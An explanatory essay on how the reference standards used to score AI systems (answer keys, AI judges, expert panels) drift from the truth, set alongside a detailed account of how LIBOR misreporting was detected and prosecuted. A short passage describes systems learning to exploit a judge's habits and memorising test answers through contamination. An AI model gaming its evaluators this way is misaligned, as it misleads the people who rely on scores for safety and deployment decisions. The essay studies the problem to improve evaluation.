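# When trusted reference standards for judging AI stop tracking the truth

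## What reference standards are and how they go wrong

An AI evaluation gives a system a set of tasks and marks its outputs against a reference, which is whatever the evaluation treats as correct. The reference may be a list of answers, a second AI model or a group of people who know the subject. The score depends on both the system and the reference, but someone reading a results table sees only one number. If the reference has moved away from the truth, the scores still appear in the usual format and range, much as LIBOR, the interest-rate benchmark, was published every day while it diverged from what banks were paying to borrow.

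These scores can affect safety decisions, deployment and funding. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that evaluation results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to release. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a US defence agency's 1987 speech benchmark helped bring on a long shortage of AI funding after AI did no better on it than plain statistical methods.

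### Answer keys, judges and panels

The most common reference is an answer key. GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, is typical. The model works out a short answer, and a program marks it correct if it matches the stored one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from conference papers published up to 2024 and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, while 17.1% used AI judges and 13.0% used human ratings. A suite of software tests is also an answer key, and code that passes the tests is marked correct even if they check the wrong things.

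Exact matching doesn't work when a good answer can take many forms, as medical advice can. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, therefore uses a judge, an AI model that grades the outputs of other AI systems. Physicians wrote the criteria, and GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each one. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied this method to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, and sent each of 41,180 criteria to GPT-4.1 as a separate request. Compared against 6,200 grades from physicians, the judge scored 0.707 on macro-F1, a measure where 1 is perfect. Physicians also disagree with one another, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 matched them about as well as they matched each other.

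The third kind is a human panel. For *GDPval* (2025), a test built from realistic work assignments, experts in the relevant occupation looked at a request and its source files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time.

### Target, gap and drift

Each of these references stands in for a true quantity, called its target. The target for a GSM8K item is whether the answer is actually right, and the target for a GDPval assignment is which piece of work is actually better.

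Evaluators rarely observe the target directly. Often the reason is cost, since paying for an hour of expert time per comparison is impractical for a hundred thousand outputs. Many benchmarks also aim to measure something more general than single answers, such as mathematical reasoning, which social scientists call a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that researchers cannot measure a construct directly, as they can a person's height, and have to infer it from indicators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Japan, the European Union and the United States, warns in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that once evaluators decide to automate grading, they tend to favour whatever a machine can score easily, and this proxy can displace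 what they wanted to know.

The gap is the average difference between the reference's verdicts and the target, taken over the items it is now grading. Write *r* = 1 if the reference passes an answer and 0 if it fails it, and *t* = 1 if the answer is truly right and 0 if it is not. Then

gap = average of (*r* − *t*).

If a judge passes 72% of a model's answers and 65% are actually right, the gap is +7 percentage points. A reference that is too harsh has a negative gap. The gap can be zero even when there are many individual mistakes, as long as they cancel out.

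Drift is a change in the gap over time. It distorts comparisons between this year's score and last year's, whereas a constant gap affects both scores equally and cancels out. If last year's score was 65% with no gap and this year's is 72% with a gap of +7 points, the system has not improved.

### Reliability and validity

A reference is reliable if it gives the same verdict each time it grades the same answer, and valid if it gives the right verdict. One can check reliability by running the grading twice, but validity is harder to check because that requires some access to the target.

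An AI judge can be consistent and still be biased. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would pass a repeat test perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges on three sets of graded answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliability above 0.95, meaning that they almost always repeated their own verdicts. Both also favoured answers based on their position. Qwen 3 8B saw every pair in both orders, but its choices were 19 points away from an even split between first and second place.

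Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare such an instrument to a thermometer welded to one reading. They edited scientific claims, changing only the wording in some cases and the substance in others, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Human annotators decided which edits ought to alter the verdict. Across seven judges, compared at a similar level of steadiness, the verdict held on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

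Evaluators usually support a reference by reporting how often it agrees with people, but that figure can stay high while the gap between the reference's pass rate and the true pass rate grows. Suppose a judge matches the truth on 90 of every 100 answers. In spring it wrongly passes five and wrongly fails five, so the gap is zero. By autumn it wrongly passes ten and wrongly fails none. Agreement is still 90%, because it counts mistakes regardless of their direction, but the gap is now +10 points.

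Luck inflates agreement as well. If a judge and a human each pass 90% of answers, and neither pays any attention to the content, they will still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this: it is 0 when two graders agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. For the judge with the highest kappa on one widely used set, Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51. (The raw figure leaves out pairs that people had called ties, so the comparison is a little rough.)

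Agreement among several AI judges is weaker evidence still, since they may share the same mistakes. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, had three AI judges and three people score legal reasoning for comprehensiveness. The AI judges agreed with each other far more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09 on a chance-corrected scale), but each correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). Those correlations may be low partly because the people agreed so little on exact scores, which makes their average a noisy standard that anything would correlate poorly with. The study therefore gives good evidence that agreement among AI judges can't replace a check against people, but it is less reliable as a measure of how far off these judges were.

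### Three routes to drift

**The reference changes.** When an evaluator switches to a newer judge model, or the provider updates the current one, scores can move even though the graded answers haven't changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls this "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". The new judge may be more capable, or it may just have different biases, and the score alone doesn't show which. The size of the effect is hard to guess in advance. On 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers, replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with a 4-billion-parameter one raised the share of correct verdicts from 46%, which is below chance, to 62%. Successive releases of another judge, MiniMax M2, differed by about two points at most on the paired-answer tests.

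Some replacements are easy to miss. The version of *HealthBench* in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of tests, uses GPT-4o-mini as its default judge, while OpenAI uses GPT-4.1, so two "HealthBench scores" can come from different references. Other replacements are deliberate. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, graded GDPval tasks with an AI judge instead of the expert panel. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%, so this result doesn't establish that the judge matches the 71% agreement among experts. OpenAI also acknowledges "temporal drifts" in both its evaluation pipelines and user traffic when describing tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking on conversations modelled on real use.

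**Systems may outgrow a fixed reference standard.** According to The Decoder's report on HealthBench, doctors in September 2024 could still improve a model's answers by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring physicians, with GPT-4.1 also doing the grading. If experts can no longer write a better answer than the system's, it is less certain that they, or criteria they wrote earlier, can identify its remaining faults.

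Systems may also learn the reference's habits. Developers keep the versions that score well, so if a judge favours confident prose, they will end up with systems that write it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats this as one case of a general pattern in which a proxy stops tracking its target once people optimise for the proxy. References often have habits that systems can exploit. Chen and colleagues found that predictors reading only the surface form of two answers could reproduce 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a common set of paired answers. Systems may also have seen the test questions or answers in their training data, which is called contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that leading models could reproduce some of that coding test's reference fixes from memory.

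**The truth changes.** An answer key from 2023 gives China as the world's most populous country. The right answer is now India, so a model with current knowledge is marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which uses this example, checked five popular factual benchmarks against the web. Among questions whose answers can change over time, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers were out of date by July 2025. The automated search used for the check was right about 90% of the time, so some of the answers counted as outdated are probably still correct. It is clearer that outdated keys favor models with older knowledge. On one benchmark, 24% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to time-sensitive questions were up to date but marked wrong.

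### A fixed key whose verdicts change meaning

The second route is the least intuitive, because nobody touches the reference and no fact expires. A small calculation shows how it works.

If an answer key is wrong on 10% of its items, right answers to those items get marked wrong. Suppose the errors are random with respect to which questions the model can answer, and a wrong answer never matches a wrong entry in the key. If the model is right half the time, then out of 100 answers, the 50 wrong ones are marked wrong, and so are 5 of the 50 right ones. So 5 of the 55 recorded failures, or about 9%, are spurious.

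Then grade a model that is truly right 95% of the time. Only 5 answers in 100 are wrong, but 9.5 of the 95 right ones meet a faulty entry. Of 14.5 recorded failures, 9.5 are spurious, or about 66%. In general, with true accuracy *a* and a share *e* of wrong entries,

spurious share of failures = *ea* / (*ea* + 1 − *a*).

| True accuracy | Recorded score | Gap (points) | Spurious share of failures |
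|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | −5 | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | −8 | 29% |
| 95% | 85.5% | −9.5 | 66% |
| 99% | 89.1% | −9.9 | 91% |

The key is the same in every row, but nearly all the "wrong" marks it gives the weakest model are due to the model's mistakes, while nearly all those it gives the strongest are due to errors in the key. The gap also widens from −5 to almost −10 points, which is drift by the definition above. Progress among the strongest models becomes hard to see, because between the last two rows the true error rate falls by four fifths while recorded failures fall by about a quarter. Contamination would push the gap the other way, since a model that had memorised the whole key, including its wrong entries, would score 100% while being right on 90% of items, a gap of +10 points.

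Real keys show the same pattern. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a human relabelling of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs for testing image classifiers, and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among images that one older classifier got wrong, and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. The relabelling is itself a reference, and a second one puts the overall share at 15.7% and the share for the group of 66 at 69%. However, the assumption that wrong answers never match wrong entries fails here. The older classifier failed about a quarter of all images, so by these figures it must have given the faulty label, and got credit for it, on roughly a third of the mislabelled ones. It had trained on ImageNet labels and may have picked up some of their mistakes.

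Text benchmarks have the problem too. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from fifteen older benchmarks and found that, in most of them, faulty labels or questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures. About 5% of GSM8K was faulty when the best models were scoring around 95% on it. Faults on that scale could hide the real mistakes that models still made. After the researchers cleaned up the samples, most of the models still failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink", where they had to say whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

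## How LIBOR's drift from real borrowing costs was detected

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a daily estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another without collateral. Banks wrote it into mortgages, company loans and derivatives, so a borrower might owe "three-month LIBOR plus 20 basis points" (0.2 percentage points). Much of its use was in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange interest payments, usually a fixed payment for one that follows a benchmark. Swaps based on dollar LIBOR had a face value of more than $100 trillion in June 2007, according to *Recent Concerns Regarding LIBOR's Credibility* (Cheun and Raskin, 2008), an internal briefing at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

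LIBOR was, in effect, an expert panel. The reference was the average of the banks' own quotes, and the target was the rate they would have had to pay to borrow. The gap, the published rate minus the true one, turned negative during the financial crisis. Estimates of its size run from about 8 to 35 basis points, depending on the date, the length of the loan and the method. Nearly five years passed between the first public remarks about low fixings, in September 2007, and the penalties against Barclays in June 2012, even though much of the evidence was available to the public every day.

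### How the banks set the rate

Each working day the British Bankers' Association (BBA), the trade body that ran LIBOR, asked every bank on a panel what rate it would pay if it sought a loan from other banks "in reasonable market size" just before 11 a.m. in London. The dollar panel had 16 banks, and each gave quotes for 15 lengths of loan, from overnight to one year. For each length, Thomson Reuters dropped the four highest and four lowest quotes and averaged the other eight. The average was that day's LIBOR for that length of loan, and it came out before noon along with all 16 quotes.

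Suppose the 16 quotes for a three-month loan run from 2.70% to 2.85% in steps of 0.01. The middle eight run from 2.74% to 2.81%, and the fix is their average, 2.775%. Then the four banks with the highest costs, which had honestly quoted 2.82% to 2.85%, all quote 2.72%. This pushes honest quotes up the ranking, so the middle eight become three quotes of 2.72% and one each of 2.73%, 2.74%, 2.75%, 2.76% and 2.77%. The fix falls to about 2.739%, although twelve of the 16 banks quoted honestly and no bank's borrowing costs changed.

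Trimming made the rate fall further here than a plain average of all 16 quotes, which would have fallen only to about 2.746%. Trimming does help against extreme quotes. If the same four banks had quoted 1%, the trimmed fix would have fallen only to 2.735%, while the plain average would have dropped to about 2.32%. But trimming does little when several banks lower their quotes by a believable amount. If every bank lowers its quote by 10 basis points, the fix also falls by 10.

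### Few loans, published names and interested traders

The banks were answering a hypothetical question. Britain's Financial Services Authority, which later fined Barclays, explains in its *Final Notice* (2012) that each bank had to use its judgement, and that submissions were not averages of what banks had paid. For some maturities, banks had little or no trading on which to base that judgement. Cheun and Raskin give the example of seven-month loans, for which banks still supplied a quote every day. As lending between banks dried up in 2007 and 2008, the same became true of more common maturities. The size of the hypothetical loan was also vague, and banks used different methods to arrive at their figures.

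A second weakness was that the quotes were public and carried each bank's name. In a nervous market, a high quote seemed to show that other banks didn't trust the bank that gave it. On 3 September 2007, Barclays' quotes in three dollar maturities were 6 to 9 basis points above the next highest bank's, and a Bloomberg columnist asked that day what the market knew about Barclays. *Essays on Libor Manipulation* (Youle, 2014), a doctoral dissertation that draws on the regulators' documents, describes what followed. On 29 November, the bank's submitters, the staff who set its quotes, believed that 5.50% was the right figure for one maturity. That would have put Barclays 20 basis points above the other banks. After a call with senior treasury managers, they quoted 5.30%, the same as another bank.

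The third cause was trading profit rather than reputation. Barclays' derivatives traders held contracts that paid out according to LIBOR, and according to the FSA they knew each day what a one-basis-point move was worth to them. On swaps with a face value of $10 billion that reset for three months, one basis point is worth $250,000. The traders asked the submitters for quotes that would benefit their positions. In February 2006 one trader wrote to ask for a low three-month rate for the next three settings, after which the submitter could go "crazy" raising it. In March a submitter told another trader that the quote would end in 90, although it should have ended in 91.

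Misreporting to avoid stigma left different traces from misreporting for trading profit. A bank worried about stigma only lowered its quotes, and it had no particular interest in where the fix ended up as long as its own quote did not stand out. At Barclays, this misreporting began with the crisis, on instructions from managers. Misreporting for trading profit could raise or lower a quote, depending on the position. Individual traders had been requesting it since at least 2005 to move the fix itself.

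Cheun and Raskin knew about both incentives in May 2008 but wrote that trading positions were not the main driver of the recent suspected misquotes. That was reasonable given the information they had, but it meant their briefing dealt mostly with the stigma, while the traders' requests stayed in Barclays' message logs.

### What the funding desks knew

The earliest public notice may have been a newsletter by the research firm Wrightson ICAP on 3 September 2007. According to *LIBOR*, a New York Fed overview by Hou and Skeie (2014), the newsletter noted that the fixings were low but attributed this to a lack of lending and slow-moving quotes. Both explanations were plausible, because a panel that repeats yesterday's number for lack of new loans will also fall behind when costs rise.

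Around mid-April 2008, brokers and bank funding desks told the New York Fed that many LIBOR banks were bidding for money at up to 25 basis points above the rates they had quoted that day for the same maturity. This was the most direct evidence available at the time, because a bank that bids 2.95% can't easily maintain that it could borrow at 2.70%. The BBA had received similar formal complaints. Several of the Fed's contacts thought that discrepancies had existed since at least August 2007 and had become slightly worse since mid-March.

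Cheun and Raskin called this evidence anecdotal, though, and "up to 25" is the top of a range, not an average. The people who supplied it might have had grievances or positions of their own, and nobody outside the market could check their claims because few public sources recorded the rates on actual loans.

On 11 April 2008, five days before the first major newspaper article, Fabiola Ravazzolo, an analyst at the New York Fed, telephoned an employee of Barclays, a panel bank, and asked how reliable the dollar fixing was. According to the New York Fed's *Unofficial Transcript* (2008), the employee admitted that Barclays was not posting "an honest LIBOR". The employee said Barclays would have to pay 8 to 10 basis points above the fixing to borrow dollars from other banks for three months, and about 20 above it for a year. Barclays had earlier quoted what it thought it would pay, the employee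 said, but the *Financial Times* then charted its quotes against other banks' and its share price went down, so it brought its quotes back in line with theirs.

The employee also said that the banks most in need of cash seemed to submit the lowest quotes, the reverse of what an honest panel would produce, and that the problem was mainly in dollars. For euros, the employee said, Barclays had quoted about 4.75% the day before, close to both the fix and the rate at which it could borrow through brokers. Since the same desk, working under much the same rules, reported a serious gap in one currency and hardly any in another, it is less likely that the employee was just complaining about LIBOR in general. Still, the figures are one person's estimate, and the transcript came from Barclays. The Fed has said that it cannot vouch for the transcript's accuracy.

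According to the *Explanatory Note* that the New York Fed published with the transcript, the Barclays employee had spoken of avoiding stigma and had not said that the bank manipulated the rate for trading profit. The note says that the analyst told senior managers straight away, and that a briefing went to officials at the Fed and the US Treasury the same day. On 1 June the New York Fed's president, Timothy Geithner, sent the governor of the Bank of England a list of proposed reforms, including audits of the banks' submissions.

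### A rate that rose when people looked at it

The *Wall Street Journal* published its first article on the subject on 16 April 2008. *LIBOR Unreliable?* (Calculated Risk, 2008), a blog post from that morning, reported the article's claim that banks might be reporting rates below what they were paying, by 0.3 percentage points on one estimate. Three-month dollar LIBOR rose by 17 basis points in the two days around the article, which Cheun and Raskin noted was the largest two-day increase since the previous August. The newspaper suggested in *Libor Surges After Scrutiny Does, Too* (Mollenkamp, 2008) that banks could be responding to the doubts about their quotes. The BBA had also just said that it would enforce its rules strictly and bring forward its annual review of the panel.

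A bank's borrowing costs shouldn't depend much on whether a journalist has questioned its LIBOR submissions. If true costs held steady over those two days, the entire 17-point rise was LIBOR moving closer to them. Less than a week earlier, the Barclays employee had estimated the gap at 8 to 10 points for three-month loans, so either that estimate was too low or part of the rise reflected higher borrowing costs. News that the world's main benchmark might be false could itself have made lenders more cautious.

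A second episode, in May, allowed a partial check. The one-year rate rose by 21 basis points when LIBOR's integrity was again in the news. Cheun and Raskin compared it with derivatives whose prices reflect where traders expect the Federal Reserve to set its policy rate. Those prices suggested that changed expectations about policy did not explain a large part of the increase. The comparison can't show whether that part came from banks reporting more honestly or from new worries about banks.

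### The comparison with default insurance

The *Journal* published its best-known evidence on 29 May 2008, a comparison of LIBOR quotes with the prices of credit default swaps (CDS). The buyer of a CDS pays a regular premium for insurance on a borrower's debt, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults.

Suppose a safe three-month loan earns 2.5% a year, and insurance against a certain bank's default costs 0.6% a year. Someone who lends to that bank and buys the insurance has a roughly safe loan, so they should want about 3.1%, which leaves 2.5% after the premium. If the bank reports that it could borrow at 2.8%, its quote looks 30 basis points too low. Other people set the insurance price in a separate market, and the method gives a figure for each bank.

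FinanceProfessor Blog's *Study Casts Doubt on Key Rate* (2008) quotes an article that dates the divergence to late January 2008, when fears of bank failures grew and insurance prices rose without a matching rise in LIBOR. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal, lists Citigroup, WestLB, HBOS, J.P. Morgan Chase and UBS as the banks with significantly low quotes. Citigroup had the largest shortfall, 0.83 percentage points, according to *Opening Bell* (2008), a *Columbia Journalism Review* column.

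The finance blogger Felix Salmon was not persuaded by the newspaper's analysis. In *Defending Libor*, he reported that three academics, from Stanford, London Business School and Columbia, had approved it before publication. But he objected that the newspaper's chart began in August 2007, so readers couldn't see whether the method had given sensible answers before the crisis, when nobody suspected the quotes. This is a good objection to raise about any comparison of this kind, because a second measure is much more useful if it agreed with the first while both were working. JP Morgan's analysts also had doubts, though their employer was one of the five banks on the list.

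Later research gives further reasons to distrust a figure as large as 83 basis points. The most heavily traded CDS contracts cover five years, while LIBOR loans last a year at most, and a bank can be safe for three months without being safe for five years. King and Lewis (2020), in *Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies*, also found that the link between CDS prices and borrowing costs was strong at the peak of the crisis but close to zero for much of the period afterwards, so no fixed conversion from one to the other would have worked throughout. The *Journal* wrote that its analysis did not prove that banks were lying. It was right to check LIBOR against CDS prices, but its estimates for individual banks are better used to decide which banks to question first.

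### Quotes that agreed too well

Another group of researchers examined only the quotes, using what economists call a screen, a statistical test that flags patterns that would be improbable if everyone behaved honestly. A screen needs only data that are already available, but it doesn't prove what caused the patterns, and it can flag innocent parties or miss guilty ones. Competition authorities and litigants use screens on bids and prices to look for cartels, and evaluators can apply the same idea to AI judges and answer keys.

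In *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?*, Abrantes-Metz and Metz (2012) measured how much the middle eight quotes for one-month dollar LIBOR differed each day. From early August 2006 to early August 2007, they hardly differed at all. On 8 August 2006, 14 of the 16 banks quoted exactly 5.370%. The next day, 12 banks quoted 5.330%, a rate none of them had quoted since 30 June. The banks submitted sealed quotes and saw the others' only after publication, so they couldn't have copied one another that morning.

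Abrantes-Metz and Metz considered three explanations. The banks might have reached the same figure independently because their costs were the same, learned to follow each other without any agreement, as petrol stations at one crossroads do, or agreed on a number in advance. The first seemed unlikely because the banks differed in size and risk, and because the matching started abruptly and stopped abruptly a year later. Gradual learning should have narrowed the spread slowly, but the data showed no slow narrowing. Abrantes-Metz and Metz concluded that explicit collusion was the most likely cause, while repeating that a screen does not prove it.

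That conclusion goes further than the quotes can support. Lending to large banks seemed nearly riskless that year, and Hou and Skeie describe expectations about the Fed's policy rate as stable during the six months before August 2007. Banks that all looked safe would have paid nearly the same rate, and rounding would have made their quotes identical. In Youle's data on three-month loans, about 65% of quotes were whole basis points. News that every bank had read could have moved their quotes together overnight. None of this explains why the matching began so suddenly. But the US regulator's 2012 announcement on Barclays describes requests from traders and orders from managers, and no agreement across the whole panel to quote one number.

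The quotes were most alike in the year before the crisis and spread out on 9 August 2007, just when the stigma problem started. Unusual agreement was therefore a sign that the panel was not measuring each bank's costs separately, but it did not help detect the later underreporting, when the quotes varied more and were further from the truth.

### Why early studies could not settle the question

Analysts checked LIBOR against other rates, but those rates had faults of their own. In April 2008 analysts pointed out that LIBOR had fallen below a series the Federal Reserve Board published for three-month Eurodollar deposits, which are dollar deposits held outside the United States. Cheun and Raskin report that some of these analysts realised only gradually that the series came from the broker ICAP, which supplied it at around 9:30 a.m. in New York, three and a half hours after the LIBOR fixing.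 ICAP meant the figures to reflect the upper end of what leading banks were paying. The figures were also indicative quotes, meaning rough estimates of the market rate that committed nobody to lend, so the analysts had compared LIBOR with another estimate rather than with the rates on actual loans.

Youle compared LIBOR with a Eurodollar bid rate, which he describes as an aggregate of actual bids by dealers. LIBOR was an offered rate, and in a working market the rate lenders ask is higher than the rate borrowers bid. Before August 2007, the banks' LIBOR quotes were 6 to 12 basis points above the bid rate. LIBOR then fell below the bid rate and stayed 10 to 40 basis points below it until late summer 2011. A sound benchmark would be unlikely to show this reversal. But posted bids were not completed loans, and the Fed's contacts said in 2008 that many banks paid well over their posted bids,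 particularly for large amounts.

Kuo and colleagues at the New York Fed compared LIBOR with the bids that banks made in the Federal Reserve's emergency loan auctions, and with loan rates they inferred from records of payments between banks. According to Youle's summary, LIBOR was 10 to 30 basis points lower than these rates just after the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, and statistically indistinguishable from them at other times. The auction bids are stronger evidence than a broker's opinion because banks had to honour them. The inferred rates are weaker evidence because researchers have to guess which payments were loans.

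Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues completed the first academic screen of LIBOR, *LIBOR Manipulation?*, in August 2008. They extended the *Journal*'s analysis by comparing LIBOR with other short-term rates, and the banks' quotes with CDS prices and the banks' market values, before and after the crisis began. They found anomalies in the individual quotes, especially that they hardly varied before August 2007, but judged the evidence "inconsistent with an effective manipulation of the level" of LIBOR.

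The finding and the later confessions can both be true. Traders often wanted to move LIBOR by one basis point or less, and comparisons with other interest rates can't detect so small a change because the rates ordinarily drift apart by more than that for many reasons. The larger gap, driven by stigma, was also hard to detect because it opened during a crisis that was distorting every other rate.

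Economists at the Bank for International Settlements emphasized this second difficulty. A lender to a bank wants compensation both for the risk of default (credit risk) and for the risk of having its cash tied up when it needs it (liquidity risk). In a crisis both risks rise, by different amounts in different markets. Rates could therefore diverge even if every bank reported honestly, and Hou and Skeie cited studies that attributed the divergence to liquidity, credit quality and the design of the rates. In 2014 they still described the statistical evidence of manipulation as limited and thought the banks' internal messages had been far more important in showing intent.

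### A test for the trading motive

Connan Snider and Thomas Youle first worked out how a bank would set its quotes if it wanted to move LIBOR, then looked for that pattern in the actual quotes. Their test doesn't require a second interest rate, so it avoids most of the problems with the earlier comparisons.

In the honest panel from before, quotes ran from 2.70% to 2.85%. If the bank at 2.80% would profit from a lower fix, it can bring the fix down from 2.775% to about 2.766% by lowering its quote to 2.73%, the fourth-lowest quote among the other 15 banks. Going further, to 2.72% or even 2.60%, doesn't change the fix, because Thomson Reuters discards the bank's quote and the same eight quotes remain in the middle. It would bring no extra profit and make the lie easier to notice. So a bank that wants a low fix should tend to stop at the fourth-lowest of the other banks' quotes, and one that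 wants a high fix should tend to stop at the fourth-highest. Youle calls these the pivotal quotes.

In the model, a bank's best quote *q* is

*q* = *c* + (*v* / 8*δ*) × *G*

where *c* is its true borrowing cost and *v* is what it gains when LIBOR rises (a negative number if it profits from a fall). *δ* stands for how steeply the expected penalty grows as the quote moves away from the truth, and *G* is the chance that the quote will end up among the eight that count. The 8 is there because each counted quote has a weight of one eighth. Outside the pivotal quotes *G* drops to zero, and with it the reason to lie.

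Some traders understood this arithmetic. In November 2005, a Barclays trader wrote that the bank had to get "kicked out" of the next day's fixings because it needed a low rate. A low quote helps even when it is discarded, because it pushes a higher quote into the discarded group at the top.

Honest quotes also cluster to some extent, so Snider and Youle needed a benchmark for how much clustering to expect. Using daily three-month dollar quotes from January 2005 to early 2011, they fitted a statistical model that predicts each bank's quote from the recent quotes of the whole panel. The model allows similar banks to move together over long periods, but does not allow a bank to follow whichever competitor is fourth-lowest that day. They counted the quotes just below the pivotal quote and those on or just above it, and compared both counts with the model's predictions.

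The real quotes clustered on the side where a manipulator would stop. For the lower pivotal quote, the difference was significant at the 1% level for almost every period and counting-window width tested. The exception was the last period, from October 2009 to January 2011, with a window of one basis point. The pattern also appeared before the crisis, which fits the traders' messages from 2005 and 2006.

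In simulations, the test detected a manipulating bank at least 97% of the time when the banks lowered LIBOR by an average of 0.83 basis points. When they lowered it by only 0.22 basis points, the test detected a manipulating bank in 50% to 60% of the samples of 150 or 250 days. Both effects are far too small for a comparison with CDS prices to reveal.

Stigma does not easily explain why quotes clustered at the fourth-lowest place. Frightened banks did copy each other, as Barclays did on 29 November 2007 when it matched another bank's figure, but copying produces ties anywhere in the range. Newspaper charts showed which banks were high and which were low, so a bank worried about stigma had no reason to aim for fourth-lowest in particular. The test is much less reliable as evidence about a single bank than about the panel as a whole. If an honest bank happens to be fourth-lowest and manipulators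 move towards it, its quote is tied with theirs and looks just as suspicious.

### How large the gap became

The bunching test detects a motive but gives little information about the total error, most of which probably came from stigma. King and Lewis, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated the total error with 12 years' hindsight. They split each bank's individual quotes from August 2007 to June 2013 into parts for credit risk, liquidity and misreporting.

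They addressed some weaknesses in the *Journal*'s comparison. They drew a curve through all of a bank's CDS prices on a given day, usually 11 prices for periods from six months to 30 years, and read off the value for the length of loan they needed, whereas the *Journal* had used five-year insurance for a three-month loan. They left out days when short-term prices were missing or the curve fitted badly. They also took account of the banks' incentives to misreport, drawing on work by Snider and Youle, among others.

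They estimate that misreporting lowered the published rate by as much as 35 basis points at the height of the crisis. The effect varied over time, across banks and across lengths of loan, so the 35-point figure does not apply to every LIBOR fixing of the period. When they set misreporting to zero in the model, it fitted the data much worse and implied that credit risk hardly mattered to lenders, which contradicts other research on the weeks after Lehman's failure.

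The figure still depends on King and Lewis's account of why banks lied, and on flawed CDS data. Dealers supply the prices, and when there have been no trades, some come from a dealer's own model. King and Lewis say they don't know how much this matters. The estimate is credible because it is close to others obtained by different means: 8 to 10 points from the Barclays employee in April 2008, up to 25 from the funding desks that month, and 10 to 30 from Kuo and colleagues after the two big failures.

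### The settlement and the courts

On 27 June 2012 Barclays settled with regulators in Britain and the United States. The FSA fined it £59.5 million, after a 30% discount for settling early. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission imposed a $200 million penalty (CFTC, 2012), and Barclays paid the Justice Department another $160 million. Hou and Skeie put the total at $453.6 million.

Both regulators treated misconduct to help traders separately from misconduct to protect Barclays' reputation. Mortgage Solutions (2012) reported that the FSA identified at least 173 requests about dollar LIBOR made between January 2005 and May 2009, 11 of them based on communications with traders at other firms. According to Youle, the FSA examined about 100 messages and found Barclays' submissions consistent with what the traders wanted about 70% of the time. As for reputation, the CFTC found that senior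 managers had ordered low quotes from August 2007 to early 2009 so that the bank would not put its "head above the parapet". In October 2008, one submitter wrote of complying "reluctantly, gradually and artificially".

These findings establish that Barclays made false reports and tried to move the rate, but not how far it succeeded. The CFTC charged it with *attempted* manipulation. Barclays pointed out that its quotes during the crisis were often among the top four, which Thomson Reuters discarded. In the worked example, a bank with a true cost of 2.85% can falsely quote 2.83% without changing the fix of 2.775%. Hou and Skeie observe that a quote can be among the highest on the panel and still be too low. The measured gap in LIBOR required other banks to quote too low as well, and UBS, Royal Bank of Scotland and Rabobank reached their own settlements over the following 16 months.

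A jury convicted Tom Hayes over LIBOR in 2015. He received 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal cut to 11. Carlo Palombo received four years in 2019 over EURIBOR, a similar benchmark for euros. On 23 July 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025).

The court held that whether a submission was the submitter's genuine opinion is a question of fact for a jury. A bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion, and there was often a range of rates that a submitter could legitimately have given. A submission was false only if it was not the submitter's genuine opinion. But the judge at Hayes's trial had told the jury that a submission which took any account of trading advantage could not, as a matter of law, be genuine or honest. That instruction took away Hayes's defence that he had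 asked for favourable numbers only from within the legitimate range.

The court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes. It did not find that Hayes and Palombo were innocent, or that influencing submissions for profit was acceptable. It did not rule on whether LIBOR had been accurate, and the appeals did not concern the regulators' case against Barclays. The Serious Fraud Office, which had prosecuted the men, decided against a retrial, partly because they had already served their sentences.

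ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026) reported in October 2026 that five more traders' convictions had been quashed. Two days after that ruling, the Court of Appeal also overturned the conviction of Christian Bittar, who had pleaded guilty. Updates to the Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025) indicate that only one of its nine original convictions then remained, that of Peter Johnson, who had also pleaded guilty.

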